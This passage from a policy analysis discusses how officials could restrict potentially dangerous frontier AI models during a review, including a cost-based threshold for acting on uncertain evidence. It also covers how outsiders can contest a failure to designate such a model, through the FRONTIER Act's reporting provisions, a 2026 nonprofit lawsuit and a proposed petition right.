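The restriction should usually hold while the review is under way, because officials can't undo an attack or recall published weights. The earlier rule for designating a model in doubt applies here too, except that the cost of a mistake now grows with the length of the review. If a restriction costs the developer and its users *c* a day for *t* days, and the review will reach the right answer, holding the model back is worthwhile when the probability that it is dangerous is greater than

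*ct* / (*ct* + *L*)

If a restriction costs $5 million a day and a dangerous model could cause a $10 billion loss, restricting a model during a 30-day review is justified when there is at least a 1.5% chance that it is dangerous. For a 180-day review, the chance must be at least about 8.3%. Officials can therefore act quickly on weak evidence if they also offer a quick appeal, but they need better evidence to keep a restriction in place for months.

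This reasoning is a weaker justification for secrecy. Officials can justify hiding the test tasks throughout an appeal, but hiding the reasons for a restriction slows the review. Giving developers a summary of the reasons on the first day would help them decide whether to appeal, and some would accept the restriction once they understood it.

### Contesting a failure to designate

Outsiders who think officials have missed a dangerous model have fewer ways to object than a developer does. For pathogens, they can propose an addition when HHS asks for comments, as someone did without success for H2N2 influenza. American courts rarely order an agency to act against a particular company, and someone who fears a future attack may struggle to show the personal injury that a lawsuit requires.

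In the EU, outsiders can try to persuade the scientific panel to send the Commission an alert, but they have no right to one. They also cannot easily sue the Commission for failing to designate a model, because EU law generally limits such suits to people who were themselves owed a decision.

The FRONTIER Act would open some new routes for reporting risks and incidents. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire independent verifiers, who would report any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that members of the public could also report incidents confidentially. A company's own employees could do this too, but the bill has no whistleblower protection, so they could lose their jobs for reporting.

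These reports would help only with models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. Even if an outsider proved that a smaller model could cause a catastrophe, the Secretary could not restrict it under the bill.

In November 2026 four nonprofits went directly to court, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to freeze the development of frontier models (Nagle 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). The suit asks for far more than the designation of one model, and a judge may be reluctant to make such a broad decision about an industry.

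A narrower remedy would be a right to petition. If an outsider submitted a repeatable test, the agency would have to reply in writing within, say, 30 days and either test the model or explain why it would not. Requiring a repeatable test would discourage frivolous petitions, but it would also favour complaints about open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can test. For closed models, the agency would need to accept weaker evidence or arrange access for the petitioner, since the developer could otherwise block a petition by closing the petitioner's account.
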